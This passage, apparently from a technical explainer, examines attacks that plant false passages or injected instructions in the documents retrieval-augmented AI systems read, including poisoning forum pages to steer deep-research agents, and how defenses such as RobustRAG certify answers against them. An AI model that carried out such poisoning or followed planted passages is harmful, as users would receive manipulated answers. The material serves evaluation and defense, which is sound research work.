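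*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) finds that many existing attacks become substantially weaker when the system splits documents into chunks and reranks the results with another model. Splitting can break up a planted document, and rerankers favor coherent passages that contain an answer. The paper also presents a new attack on such systems, using planted passages that make sense on their own. Reranking may lower k' in practice, but unless someone proves a limit on what gets through, k' remains an assumption about the retriever.

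### Whether one passage in ten is realistic

Xiang and colleagues use web search to argue for a small k'. The operator trusts the search engine, and an attacker who must push malicious sites into the top results is unlikely to control all of them. Search engines also act against manipulation. Search Engine Journal reported in June 2026 that Google's spam policy now covers attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in its search results, and that Google was enforcing the policy in an update that month. It added that enforcement is difficult because planted text can read like genuine advice.

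Attackers who can write on a page that is already in the search results may not need to get a new one in. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) studies this problem in agents that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions in 11 topic groups to three open-source agents and counted how many of the retrieved pages came from eight platforms where the public can post, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

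The share was 16.7% for the agent Co-STORM, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. Co-STORM retrieved an average of 12.5 different pages per question, and 2.1 of them came from these platforms. At that rate, a list of ten would include about two pages that strangers can write on, while k' = 1 assumes an attacker controls at most one.

However, k' counts only the pages that attackers have altered for a given question, not every page they could edit. The researchers' simplest attack altered one page per topic, so it stayed within k' = 1. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search-result snippet of a frequently retrieved page. When that page came up, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented product or business, depending on the agent. None of the three agents had a certified defense, so these results don't contradict RobustRAG's guarantee. They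 suggest that the modification ball is the more relevant one, because the altered page was already in the results. That ball also covers an attacker who can only add a comment, since it allows the entire passage to be replaced.

STORM also retrieved each of 163 user-generated pages for at least two questions in the same topic group, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. Certified accuracy gives the attacker a fresh budget for each question, which is more realistic when one altered page can appear in the results for many questions.

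An attacker who posts on several pages can exceed k' = 1. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov also altered the three most frequently retrieved pages for each topic and, in another test, every page retrieved from a single forum. With STORM, the share of runs in which at least one altered page reached the agent rose from 76% to 88% in the first test and 90% in the second. Two altered pages can then reach the agent for the same question, which a certificate for k' = 1 does not cover.

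These figures probably overstate the risk for ordinary factual questions. The researchers chose topics where community pages were likely to appear and manipulation could be profitable, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced almost no recurring user-generated pages. Among commercial products, Gemini Deep Research gave 12.1% of its citations to community platforms and OpenAI's Deep Research gave only 0.4%, though systems can retrieve pages they don't cite. The researchers simulated the edits without posting anything, so they could not test whether moderators would have removed the text. Moderators of some forums about medical supplements have said that people are already attempting such attacks. Many of the test questions also ask for a recommendation and have no single reference answer, so applying certified accuracy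 to them would require a different scorer.

One malicious passage in ten is a reasonable model of an attacker with a single page when the system uses a major search engine and the question is factual, with several good sources. That number is too low when most of the evidence comes from forums where one person can post in several threads, or when an attacker can add five documents to a database as easily as one. Operators in those situations need certified accuracy at a larger k'. If outsiders can edit the pages the system already retrieves, they should use the modification figure.

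## How an answer is certified

Nobody can list every passage an attacker might write, so researchers instead list the answers the system could give. If the system's design keeps that list manageable, they can score each answer, and the lowest score is a value of τ that they can prove.

The ordinary pipeline sets no such limit, because a malicious passage shares a prompt with the other nine and can affect every word of the response. Nobody has a practical way to determine every response a large language model might give after reading an arbitrary text. The only τ anyone can prove for such a system is therefore 0, even on questions where no real attack would succeed.

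RobustRAG avoids this problem with a design that Xiang and colleagues call isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question once for each group of passages, using only that group, and a fixed rule then combines the results.

### One prompt for each passage

By default each group is a single passage. With k passages, the model receives k separate prompts, each made up of the instruction i, the question q and one passage:

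$$r_j = \mathrm{LLM}(i \oplus q \oplus p_j), \qquad j = 1, \dots, k$$

Each malicious passage appears in only one of these prompts, so at most k' of the responses come from the attacker's text. The other k − k' responses are what the model would have written without an attack, provided that it always gives the same response to the same prompt. Under injection, the surviving passages are always p₁ to pₖ₋ₖ′, so researchers can collect the responses to them before any attack. They assume that the remaining k' responses could be anything. The combining rule must therefore limit how much k' arbitrary responses can change the result.

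Because the model processes each passage in isolation, it will do poorly on questions that require combining facts from two passages. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones.

Larger groups let the model compare a few passages, but certification then depends on which passages share a prompt. Suppose the system reads six passages in pairs and the attacker injects one, which pushes out p₆. The remaining clean pairs are (p₂, p₃) and (p₄, p₅) if the malicious passage is first or second, (p₁, p₂) and (p₄, p₅) if it is third or fourth, and (p₁, p₂) and (p₃, p₄) if it is fifth or sixth. Researchers have to certify all three cases and keep the lowest τ. With one passage per group, they have only one case to certify after an injection.

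### Majority voting

Multiple-choice questions allow the simplest combining rule. The model picks an option based on each passage, and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose a question has ten passages, the correct option is A, and the votes in order of passage rank are A, A, B, A, none, B, A, A, A, B. "None" means the model found no useful information in the fifth passage. With no attacker, A wins by six votes to three.

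For an injection attack, researchers count only the votes from the top k − k' passages. Write n_A for the winner's votes among them and n_B for the runner-up's. The attacker's k' passages can add at most k' votes to the runner-up and can't remove any from the winner, so the winner is safe if

$$n_A - n_B > k'$$

The lead must be larger than k', because a lead of exactly k' would let the attacker force a tie. If the condition holds, only one final answer is possible, and τ is 1 if that answer is correct.

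A modification attacker can first remove any k' of the original passages. Removing votes for A does the most damage, so the researchers apply the same test to the votes that remain after that removal.

| k' | Votes left after injection | Lead | Certified? | Worst votes left after modification | Lead | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 6, B 2 | 4 | Yes | A 5, B 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | A 5, B 2 | 3 | Yes | A 4, B 3 | 1 | No |
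| 3 | A 4, B 2 | 2 | No | A 3, B 3 | 0 | No |

The certified radius is 2 under injection and 1 under modification. A shortcut gives the modification radius. Each replaced passage can take one vote from A and give one to B, so A's lead among all ten original passages must exceed 2k'. Here that lead is 3, so the condition holds for k' = 1 but not for k' = 2.

At k' = 1 the injection attack increases A's lead from 3 to 4, because the passage that drops out had voted for B. A's lead after an attack also depends on how the passages that voted for B are ranked. If the passages ranked eighth to tenth had all voted for B and the B votes higher up had gone to A, the totals would be the same, but A's lead after two injected passages would be 5 instead of 3.

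Voting works badly when the model writes answers in its own words, because a simple count treats "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" as different answers. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests a defense modelled on RobustRAG that tries to solve this by comparing the answers' vectors. Two answers count as the same if their similarity is above 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

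With five passages, this defense reduced the success of the paper's own attack from 57.5% to 38.2%, but the paper doesn't prove that the defense limits the attacker to one vote per passage. Depending on how the grouping works, a malicious answer that resembles two different genuine answers might cause the system to merge them, or to split a group that would have won. Isolation is therefore not enough for a certificate without a proven limit on the attacker's influence under the combining rule.

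### Keeping the words that recur

Xiang and colleagues' first rule for free text counts words. The model reads each passage separately and either answers the question or replies "I don't know". The system ignores the refusals and extracts informative words, such as nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, from each remaining response. It also extracts phrases made of neighboring informative words. Each word counts once per response, so a passage that leads the model to write "Fuji" a hundred times adds only one to the count for "Fuji".

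The system then discards every keyword whose count is below a threshold μ:

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

The operator chooses α and β, and n is the number of responses that are not refusals. The threshold is β when many passages produce an answer, but drops to αn when few do, because the system might otherwise discard every keyword. The model then receives the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, along with the original question and an instruction to answer using these suggestions. It doesn't see the passages again, so the final prompt depends only on which keywords survive, and an attacker can affect the answer only by changing that set.

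To certify an answer, researchers collect the responses to the k − k' surviving passages and count the keywords in them. Some of the k' malicious passages may lead to refusals, so let e be the number that don't. The threshold is then min(α(n + e), β), where n now counts only the genuine responses that aren't refusals. A malicious response can raise a keyword's count by one but can't lower it, which sorts the keywords into three groups:

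- Keywords that already reach the threshold always stay.
- Keywords that would fall short even with e more mentions never stay.
- The attacker decides whether the keywords in between stay.

In this example, α = 0.3 and β = 3, and there are nine genuine responses, which all give an answer, and one malicious response. The threshold is the smaller of 0.3 × 10 and 3, both of which are 3. The counts below are invented for a question about the highest mountain.

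| Keyword | Count in the nine genuine responses | Highest count the attacker can produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 7 | 8 | Always kept |
| Earth | 4 | 5 | Always kept |
| Himalayas | 2 | 3 | Attacker decides |
| Nepal | 2 | 3 | Attacker decides |
| K2 | 1 | 2 | Never kept |
| Fuji | 0 | 1 | Never kept |

The attacker can add "Himalayas", "Nepal", both or neither, so there are four possible final prompts, all containing "Everest" and "Earth". Researchers run the model on all four. If every response contains the reference answer, τ is 1. If adding "Nepal" alone makes the model answer "Nepal", τ is 0, even though the attacker added nothing false.

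In the remaining case, the malicious passage leads to a refusal. The threshold is then the smaller of 2.7 and 3, and the system keeps only "Everest" and "Earth", which gives one of the four prompts already listed. Under modification, the researchers repeat this procedure for each of the ten possible sets of nine surviving passages and keep the lowest τ.

The settings make a large difference. With α = 0.2, the same ten responses give a threshold of 2. "Himalayas" and "Nepal" are then always in the final prompt, and the attacker controls "K2" and every other word that appears in exactly one genuine response. That group is likely to be much larger, because it includes any stray detail from a single passage.

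Xiang and colleagues report α as 0.2 for their main experiments and 0.3 for the experiment comparing injection with modification. The certified accuracies for Mistral-7B under injection are the same in both, so one value of α may be a misprint. Anyone reproducing these figures would need to find out which value is right.

The method also requires the threshold to be higher than the number of malicious responses. Otherwise, the attacker's words can reach it even if no genuine passage supports them. Suppose α is 0.2 and only four genuine passages lead to an answer. With one malicious response, the threshold is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so "Fuji" or any other word passes with a single mention. The attacker then has an unlimited choice of final prompts, and the question should score 0.

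The procedure printed in the paper does not test for this, because it builds the attacker-controlled group only from words in the genuine responses. It would leave out "Fuji" and might certify an answer that an attacker could break. The paper doesn't say whether the code behind its results includes the missing check. With β = 3, the same problem affects every question once k' reaches 3, so a valid certificate against three malicious responses requires a higher β.

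### Adding up next-word probabilities

Reducing a response to keywords loses little information when the answer is a name, but much more when it is a paragraph. Xiang and colleagues' second rule for free text therefore combines the passages while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

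In this version of RobustRAG, the model calculates those probabilities separately for each passage, with the question and the response so far in the prompt. The system leaves out any passage for which a reply of "I don't know" has a probability of 0.99 or more. It then adds up each token's probabilities across the remaining passages and compares the two highest totals. If they differ by more than a setting called η, the system writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without any passages, which no attacker can influence through retrieval. It repeats these steps until the response is complete.

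Suppose six of nine genuine passages give "Everest" a probability of 0.9 and "K2" 0.05, while the other three give "Everest" 0.2 and "K2" 0.5. The totals are 6.0 for "Everest" and 1.8 for "K2", a gap of 4.2.

A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so one malicious passage can add at most 1 to either total. Write A and B for the two highest totals from the genuine passages, and x and y for what k' malicious passages add to them. Both x and y lie between 0 and k', so the new gap stays within k' of the old one:

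$$(A - B) - k' \;\le\; (A + x) - (B + y) \;\le\; (A - B) + k'$$

Four cases follow, depending on how the original gap compares with η and k'.

| Gap from the genuine passages | Possible next token | Range at k' = 1, η = 0 | Range at k' = 1, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than η + k' | The top token | Above 1 | Above 5 |
| More than $\lvert \eta - k' \rvert$, up to η + k' | The top token or the no-passage token | Never happens | Above 3, up to 5 |
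| More than 0, up to η − k' | The no-passage token | Never happens | Above 0, up to 3 |
| Anything else | Possibly any token, so τ is recorded as 0 | 1 or less | Only an exact tie |

With η = 4, even an exact tie would be harmless. One malicious passage could create a gap of at most 1, so the system would still use the no-passage token.

Certification starts from an empty response and adds one token at a time. In the first and third cases, only one next token is possible, so the researchers add it and continue. In the second case, the attacker can choose between two tokens, so the researchers follow both, and the possible responses form a branching tree. If no branch reaches the fourth case, the tree contains every response the attacker could cause, and the lowest score among them is τ. Ten successive branching points would give 1,024 responses. For some of the biographies, the tree grew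 so large that Xiang and colleagues scored only a random sample of the responses, so the lowest score they found is not a proven minimum.

At k' = 1 and η = 0, the paper's setting for short answers, the tree never branches. A gap above 1 fixes the next token, and a gap of 1 or less ends the attempt. In the example, the gap of 4.2 fixes "Everest". This setting is stricter than the definition of certified accuracy, because it can certify a response only if every token is fixed. If the totals for "Mount" and "Everest" are close at the first step, certification fails even though both openings would probably lead to a correct answer.

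At η = 4, certification never has to cover an unlimited set of responses, but the system often chooses words without using the passages. The gap of 4.2 falls in the second case, so one malicious passage can make the system write the no-passage token instead of "Everest". A gap of 2 always leads to the no-passage token, even when the passages support the right answer. This is often harmless in a biography, where many of the words follow from the grammar of the sentence. For a question about this morning's news, the model's answer without passages is probably wrong, and the certificate then shows only that a wrong answer is possible. Xiang and colleagues found that higher values of η sometimes improved certified accuracy against larger attacks on Natural Questions, but not on recent news. They attribute the difference to how well Mistral could answer each set of questions without passages.

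The next-word version also requires the model's token probabilities. Keyword counting needs only the text of the responses, so it works with any model. Xiang and colleagues did not test the next-word version on GPT-3.5 because every token would have required a separate request to OpenAI's API for each passage.

### Certificates that fail on safe answers

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an answer that an attack could break, and complete if it certifies every answer that no attack could break. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that complete methods for image classifiers had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, far fewer than a modern language model has. Most researchers therefore use sound but incomplete methods, which either certify an answer or decline to.

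RobustRAG's methods aim for soundness by checking a set of responses that is at least as large as the real one. Let ℛ' be the responses an attacker could actually cause and ℛ the responses on the researchers' list. If ℛ' is contained in ℛ, then

$$\hat{\tau} = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} M(r, a) \;\le\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}'} M(r, a) = \tau$$

Extra responses on the list can only lower the result, so they never lead to a false certificate. The "Fuji" that the keyword procedure overlooked matters because a missing response can lead to one.

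Some of the extra responses come from assuming that the attacker's passages can produce any output. In the keyword example, the attacker fully controls whether "Himalayas" and "Nepal" appear in the malicious response, but finding a passage that makes the model write one word and not the other might be difficult or impossible. The next-word version similarly assumes that a malicious passage can raise any token's probability to 1.

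A question can also fail because checking it would take too much computing time. Xiang and colleagues set a limit of 15 disputed keywords, which already gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets, each requiring a run of the model. A question with 16 disputed keywords scores 0, even if the model would have answered "Everest" for all 65,536 sets. With more computing time, they could raise the limit and might report a higher certified accuracy for the same system.

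Voting is much closer to complete. In the worked case, the certificate fails at k' = 3 under injection because three passages that persuade the model to choose B would give B five votes against four for A. The answer is therefore breakable if the attacker can write such passages. The only other gap is a possible tie, which the tie-breaking rule might settle in favor of the correct option.

### Why live answers have no certificate

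Someone using RobustRAG in a product would run only the answering procedure, which accepts whatever passages the retriever returns, corrupted or not. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, this procedure took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as the undefended system. Certification is a separate procedure that needs the reference answer and the clean passages.

Researchers know which passages they started with and can work out what an attacker could do to the list, but an operator's list may already be corrupted. Even if nine responses from a live list agree, the operator cannot begin certification as Xiang and colleagues define it, because some of the nine might be the attacker's.

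An operator could still run a weaker check on multiple-choice voting. Suppose one option leads by more than 2k' votes on a list with up to k' malicious passages. Restoring the original passages can reduce that lead by at most 2k', so the same option would have won on the clean list. The operator would then know that the attack didn't change the outcome, but not whether the winning option was correct.

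Certification can also be slow, since each question may need thousands of runs of the model. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues used only 100 questions from each question-answering dataset.

### Certificates that allow a small chance of error

RobustRAG's certificates are deterministic, except for the random sampling of some biographies. Once researchers have the responses to the genuine passages, they count, compare and check every remaining possibility.

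Cohen and colleagues' certificates for images are probabilistic. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the label that an ordinary classifier gives most often. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and σ the strength of the noise. If p is above one half, no change smaller than the radius R can alter the result:

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

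Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve. For a probability of 0.84, that distance is about 1, so the radius is about σ.

Since nobody can calculate p exactly, the procedure first classifies 100 copies to guess the leading label, then another 100,000 to find a value that p very probably exceeds. It uses that value in the formula. Cohen and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, written α = 0.001 (unrelated to the α in keyword counting). At that rate, 500 pictures would produce half a false certificate on average, so the effect on a reported percentage is negligible. They still call the result approximate certified accuracy.

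Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ, which is why their curves drop suddenly to zero.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

RobustRAG's proofs assume that the model gives the same response to the same prompt during the test and in use. Xiang and colleagues rely on greedy decoding for this, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions.

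*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why this affects hosted models. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though identical batches would give identical results.

The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one of their examples, "know" was more likely than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was slightly more likely in another (46.65% to 46.64%). On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning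 model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long chains of reasoning, it was about 2 points.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities over 50 runs. About 90% of those they examined varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Nearly all the larger differences affected tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where several candidates were plausible. They also point out that two runs are less likely to diverge on a short answer than on a long one, because a short answer has fewer tokens that can differ, which should help a system that replies with a name or a date.

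How much this weakens a certificate depends on the combining rule. In the voting example, A leads by 4 at k' = 1. If rounding changes one genuine vote from A to B, the lead falls to 2, which is still enough. At k' = 2 the lead is 3, and the same change would reduce it to 1 and invalidate the certificate. The next-word version at η = 0 certifies a token when the gap is 1.02 but not when it is 0.98, so a result close to the limit may hold on the researchers' machine and fail on the operator's. A cautious tester could require a somewhat larger gap than the proof does. Keyword counting has no such margin at its last step, where one run of the model produces the final answer.

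People who run an open model themselves can largely remove the problem. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made the results almost perfectly repeatable. Thinking Machines describes how to write the calculations so that batch size doesn't affect the results. Customers of a hosted model can't make either change.

Some hosted models don't offer greedy decoding. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and developers normally request greedy decoding by setting it to 0. According to OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores this setting. An error message quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a GPT-5 model rejecting every temperature except the default of 1.

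When a model samples its tokens at random, almost any token has some chance of appearing. The reachable responses to nearly every question would include a wrong one, so τ would be 0 under the strict definition even without an attacker. A useful certificate for such a model would have to guarantee a correct answer with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. Researchers would have to estimate that probability from repeated runs, as Cohen and colleagues do with noisy pictures, and accept a small chance that the certificate is false.

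## How certified accuracy differs from attack success rate

Researchers mostly judge defenses against retrieval corruption by attack success rate (ASR), as Dahal and Xiong (2026) point out in *Prevented is Not Protected*. ASR is the share of questions on which a particular attack achieves its goal. Anyone can measure it on any system they can run. But a low ASR doesn't imply high accuracy, and it gives no guarantee against untested attacks.

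### What researchers count

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a false answer to each question in advance. Zhang and colleagues measure the attack's success as the share of target questions to which the system gives that answer. The same definition covers attacks that aim for refusals, with "I don't know" as the chosen answer. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer. Empirical robust accuracy (ERA) is the share of questions that the system still answers correctly under the attack.

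Write A for an attack that someone ran, rⱼ(A) for the system's response to question j under that attack, aⱼ for the reference answer and tⱼ for the attacker's chosen answer. With a scorer M that gives 0 or 1,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(r_j(A), t_j), \qquad \mathrm{ERA}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(r_j(A), a_j)$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}}(A) = 1 - \mathrm{ERA}(A)$$

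The last equation holds only if untargeted ASR is calculated over all questions. It can also be calculated over only the questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. In that case, if a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and an attack makes 14 of those answers wrong, the untargeted ASR is 14 out of 70, or 20%. Accuracy under the attack is 56%, unless the attack also corrects some of the other answers.

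### Why 100% minus ASR is not accuracy

Suppose the attacker wants the system to answer "Mount Fuji", and the scorer looks for an exact piece of text. A response can then fall into any of four groups.

| Response | Correct? | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|
| "Mount Everest" | Yes | No |
| "Mount Fuji" | No | Yes |
| "K2" or "I don't know" | No | No |
| "Mount Everest, not Mount Fuji" | Yes | Yes |

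Accuracy and targeted ASR would add up to 100% if every response were in one of the first two rows. The other two rows change the sum:

$$\mathrm{ERA} = 1 - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}} + (\text{share with both answers}) - (\text{share with neither})$$

When Zhang and colleagues added more correct texts to the Natural Questions database, the attack success rate of PoisonedRAG fell to 11%. Accuracy under that attack was 65%, so the remaining responses, about a quarter of the total, were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted.

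A defense can reduce ASR without making more answers correct. Xiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on recent news with one false passage among the ten. The keyword version of RobustRAG cut the ASR from 31.6% to 4.6%, but accuracy under the attack stayed at 51.6%. In effect, the defense replaced the attacker's answers with refusals or other mistakes. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which presents another defense, notes that a system could get a low ASR by refusing every question. Its stated objective is therefore to minimize ASR while keeping accuracy above a chosen minimum.

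When a response contains both answers, ASR can also make the opposite error and count a harmless response as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong found this when testing TrustRAG, a defense that filters out suspicious passages and has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining ones and its own knowledge. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts, and planted one passage per question. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without the defense, but the defense removed it from 20 responses and seemed to introduce it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read those 20 new cases and found that 14 mentioned the attacker's answer only to question or reject it.

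They also had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the false answer. The model counted 35 endorsements without TrustRAG and 11 with it, and gave no clear verdict on roughly ten responses each time. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG had a higher ASR than a keyword defense adapted from RobustRAG when the researchers matched text (46% vs. 42%), but a lower one when the model judged endorsement (7% vs. 20%).

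Text matching can also count successes when there is no attack. In the same HotpotQA tests, the undefended system's responses contained the attacker's chosen answer to 17 of the 100 questions before anyone had planted a passage. The model may have made some of those mistakes by itself. Others could be accidental matches. If the chosen answer is "no", then "I don't know" matches because "know" contains those letters.

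### The order of the measures

For a given system, set of questions and scorer, certified accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under any attack that the certificate covers. Write WA(k') for the true worst-case accuracy, which is the average of the true τ values when the attacker controls k' passages. For every attack A inside the threat ball,

$$\mathrm{CA}(k') \;\le\; \mathrm{WA}(k') \;\le\; \mathrm{ERA}(A)$$

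The first inequality holds because a sound method never sets the proved value τ̂ above the true value τ. The second holds because τ is the lowest score any attack could cause on a question, so it can't be higher than the score under attack A.

Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under an attack is an upper limit. Xiang and colleagues warn against using accuracy under an attack to estimate the worst case, because a weak attack makes the estimate too high. Researchers can lower the upper limit by running several attacks and keeping the worst result for each question.

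The first inequality fails if the certificates are invalid. They could be invalid because of the overlooked "Fuji" in RobustRAG's printed keyword procedure or the random sampling behind some of its biography scores.

The second inequality fails when the attack is outside the threat ball, for example when the attacker injects two passages and the certificate covers only one. Accuracy could then fall below the certified figure even if the proof is correct.

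Comparing averages is only a weak check on a set of certificates. If a system has a certified accuracy of 38% and gets 72% of questions right under attack, the certified figure is the lower one, as expected, but a few of the certified answers might still be among the 28% that were wrong. Comparing the results question by question is much more informative. If an attack inside the ball causes even one wrong answer to a certified question, either its certificate was invalid or the system behaved differently from the model in the proof.

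Figures from different papers usually can't be ordered in this way. Dahal and Xiong's adapted keyword defense had an ASR of 60% on HotpotQA with one planted passage, compared with 15% in Xiang and colleagues' tests on recent news. The two teams used different models and questions, and Dahal and Xiong retrieved five passages instead of ten. If their adaptation kept RobustRAG's usual setting of α = 0.2, its keyword threshold with five passages would be at most 1, so every keyword from a single malicious response would pass. The high ASR therefore doesn't contradict the certificates for ten passages.

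### RobustRAG under actual attacks

Xiang and colleagues certified RobustRAG and attacked it on the same 100 news questions. They used the two kinds of attack described earlier, an injected instruction and a false passage. The results below are for Mistral-7B with one malicious passage among ten.

| | No defense | RobustRAG, keywords | RobustRAG, next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69% | 71% | 62% |
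| Certified accuracy | None | 38% | 37% |
| Accuracy under injected instruction | 5% | 72% | 57% |
| ASR of injected instruction | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| Accuracy under false passage | 16% | 72% | 56% |
| ASR of false passage | 80% | 15% | 11% |

Without a defense, the injected instruction reduced accuracy to 5%, far below the 34% that results from subtracting its ASR from 100%. At least 29 of the 100 responses therefore contained neither the right answer nor the attacker's. The false passage had a higher ASR than the injected instruction but reduced accuracy less, so which attack was worse depends on the measure.

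The same is true of the two versions of RobustRAG. Under the injected instruction, the next-word version has a lower attack success rate (5% versus 15%), but it answers 15 fewer questions correctly. Their certified accuracies are almost equal.

The keyword version has a certified accuracy of 38% and an accuracy under attack of 72%. If the certificates are valid, all 38 certified questions are among the 72 answered correctly under attack. The other 34 were correct under this attack but have no certificate. Some of them may fail under an untried attack. Others may be safe from every attack, but the proof method was too conservative to certify them, for instance because more than 15 keywords were in dispute.

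Researchers can't tell from the two percentages how many of the 34 questions belong to each group. They would have to work on each question separately. A successful attack would show that an answer is breakable, and a less conservative proof could show that it is safe, but a failed attack or a failed proof would establish neither. Even if the certification procedure's list of possible responses includes a wrong answer, the correct answer may still be safe, because the wrong one may depend on a combination of keywords that no real passage could make the model write.

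The system scored 72% with the injected instruction and 71% without an attack. The instruction must have turned at least one wrong answer into a right one, perhaps by pushing out a tenth passage that had supported a mistake. Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker can always plant a copy of the displaced passage. The injected instruction therefore can't have been the worst possible attack, and worst-case accuracy on these questions lies between 38% and 71%. Accuracy also rose under attack on Natural Questions, where the keyword version scored 61% without an attack, 62% with the injected instruction and 64% with the false passage.

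These attacks were probably far from the worst case. Xiang and colleagues repeated the false text ten times within its passage to strengthen it, but this adds little against the keyword version, which counts each word only once per response. An attacker might do better with a true but distracting word, such as "Nepal" in the earlier example. If the system then answered "Nepal", a test that checked only for "Mount Fuji" would count the attack as a failure.

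Combining the two attacks might already lower the upper limit. Each left 28 questions with wrong answers. Keeping the worse result for each question would still give 72% if these were the same 28 questions, but 44% if the two sets didn't overlap.

### Tests on newer models

Attack tests are available for many systems that have no certificate, including models much newer than Mistral-7B. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) ran five attacks on eight models, planting one document per question in a system that retrieved five passages. It used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

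| Model, on Natural Questions | Lowest ASR of the five attacks | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 34% | 60% |

No attack was the strongest on every model. The one with a 92% success rate on GPT-5.2 reached only 54% on GPT-5.5, where another reached 76%. Testing GPT-5.5 with only the first attack would have made it seem considerably safer than it was. Newer models were not consistently safer, since both GPT-5 models had a higher maximum attack success rate than GPT-4o.

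Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested RobustRAG with six of the models and found ASRs from 3% to 44%, depending on the model, dataset and attack. The 44% was for the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a dataset poorly suited to a defense that reads each passage separately. In that setting, the five attacks had ASRs from 55% to 92% without a defense and from 38% to 44% with RobustRAG. Since very different attacks gave such similar results with RobustRAG, some of the remaining "successes" may be mistakes or accidental text matches that would occur without any attack.

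Errors in a database can mislead a model even when they are accidental. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions, using documents that another model had rewritten to imitate ordinary errors. The newest of the five, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026.

| Documents retrieved | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
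| None | 78.6% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| All correct | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Correct and faulty, mixed | 95.0% | 82.4% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| All stating a wrong answer (moderate version) | 73.3% | 52.9% | 29.9% | 25.4% |
| All contradicting the right answer (moderate version) | 88.4% | 41.1% | 35.7% | 23.1% |

The models were almost equally accurate with correct documents, but their accuracy differed widely with faulty ones. Knowing the answers from memory didn't reliably protect them from wrong documents. Qwen did better than Opus without documents, but scored more than 40 points lower when every document stated a wrong answer.

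Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy with a mixed database shouldn't be used to measure worst-case robustness. Sonnet scored 82.4% in the mixed condition but 41.1% with moderately contradictory documents. It is also hard to guess which documents will do the most harm. Sonnet scored 15 points higher, at 56.1%, when the contradictions were obvious than when they were moderate.

None of these figures is a worst case in the sense of certified accuracy. In the last two rows of the table, every retrieved document is faulty, so only the model's memory supports the correct answer, and no bound on the number of malicious passages applies. But nobody designed the errors to defeat a particular model, and a deliberate attacker might do more damage with fewer documents.

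Researchers can also measure how accuracy changes as the attacker gains more passages, much like a certified accuracy curve. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted between one and five false passages among ten. They used the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer. Every model they tested, including GPT-4o, scored lower as the number of false passages rose. Adding more genuine passages while keeping one false passage barely helped. Unlike a certified curve, these results apply only to the false passages the researchers wrote.

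### When a different attack changes the result

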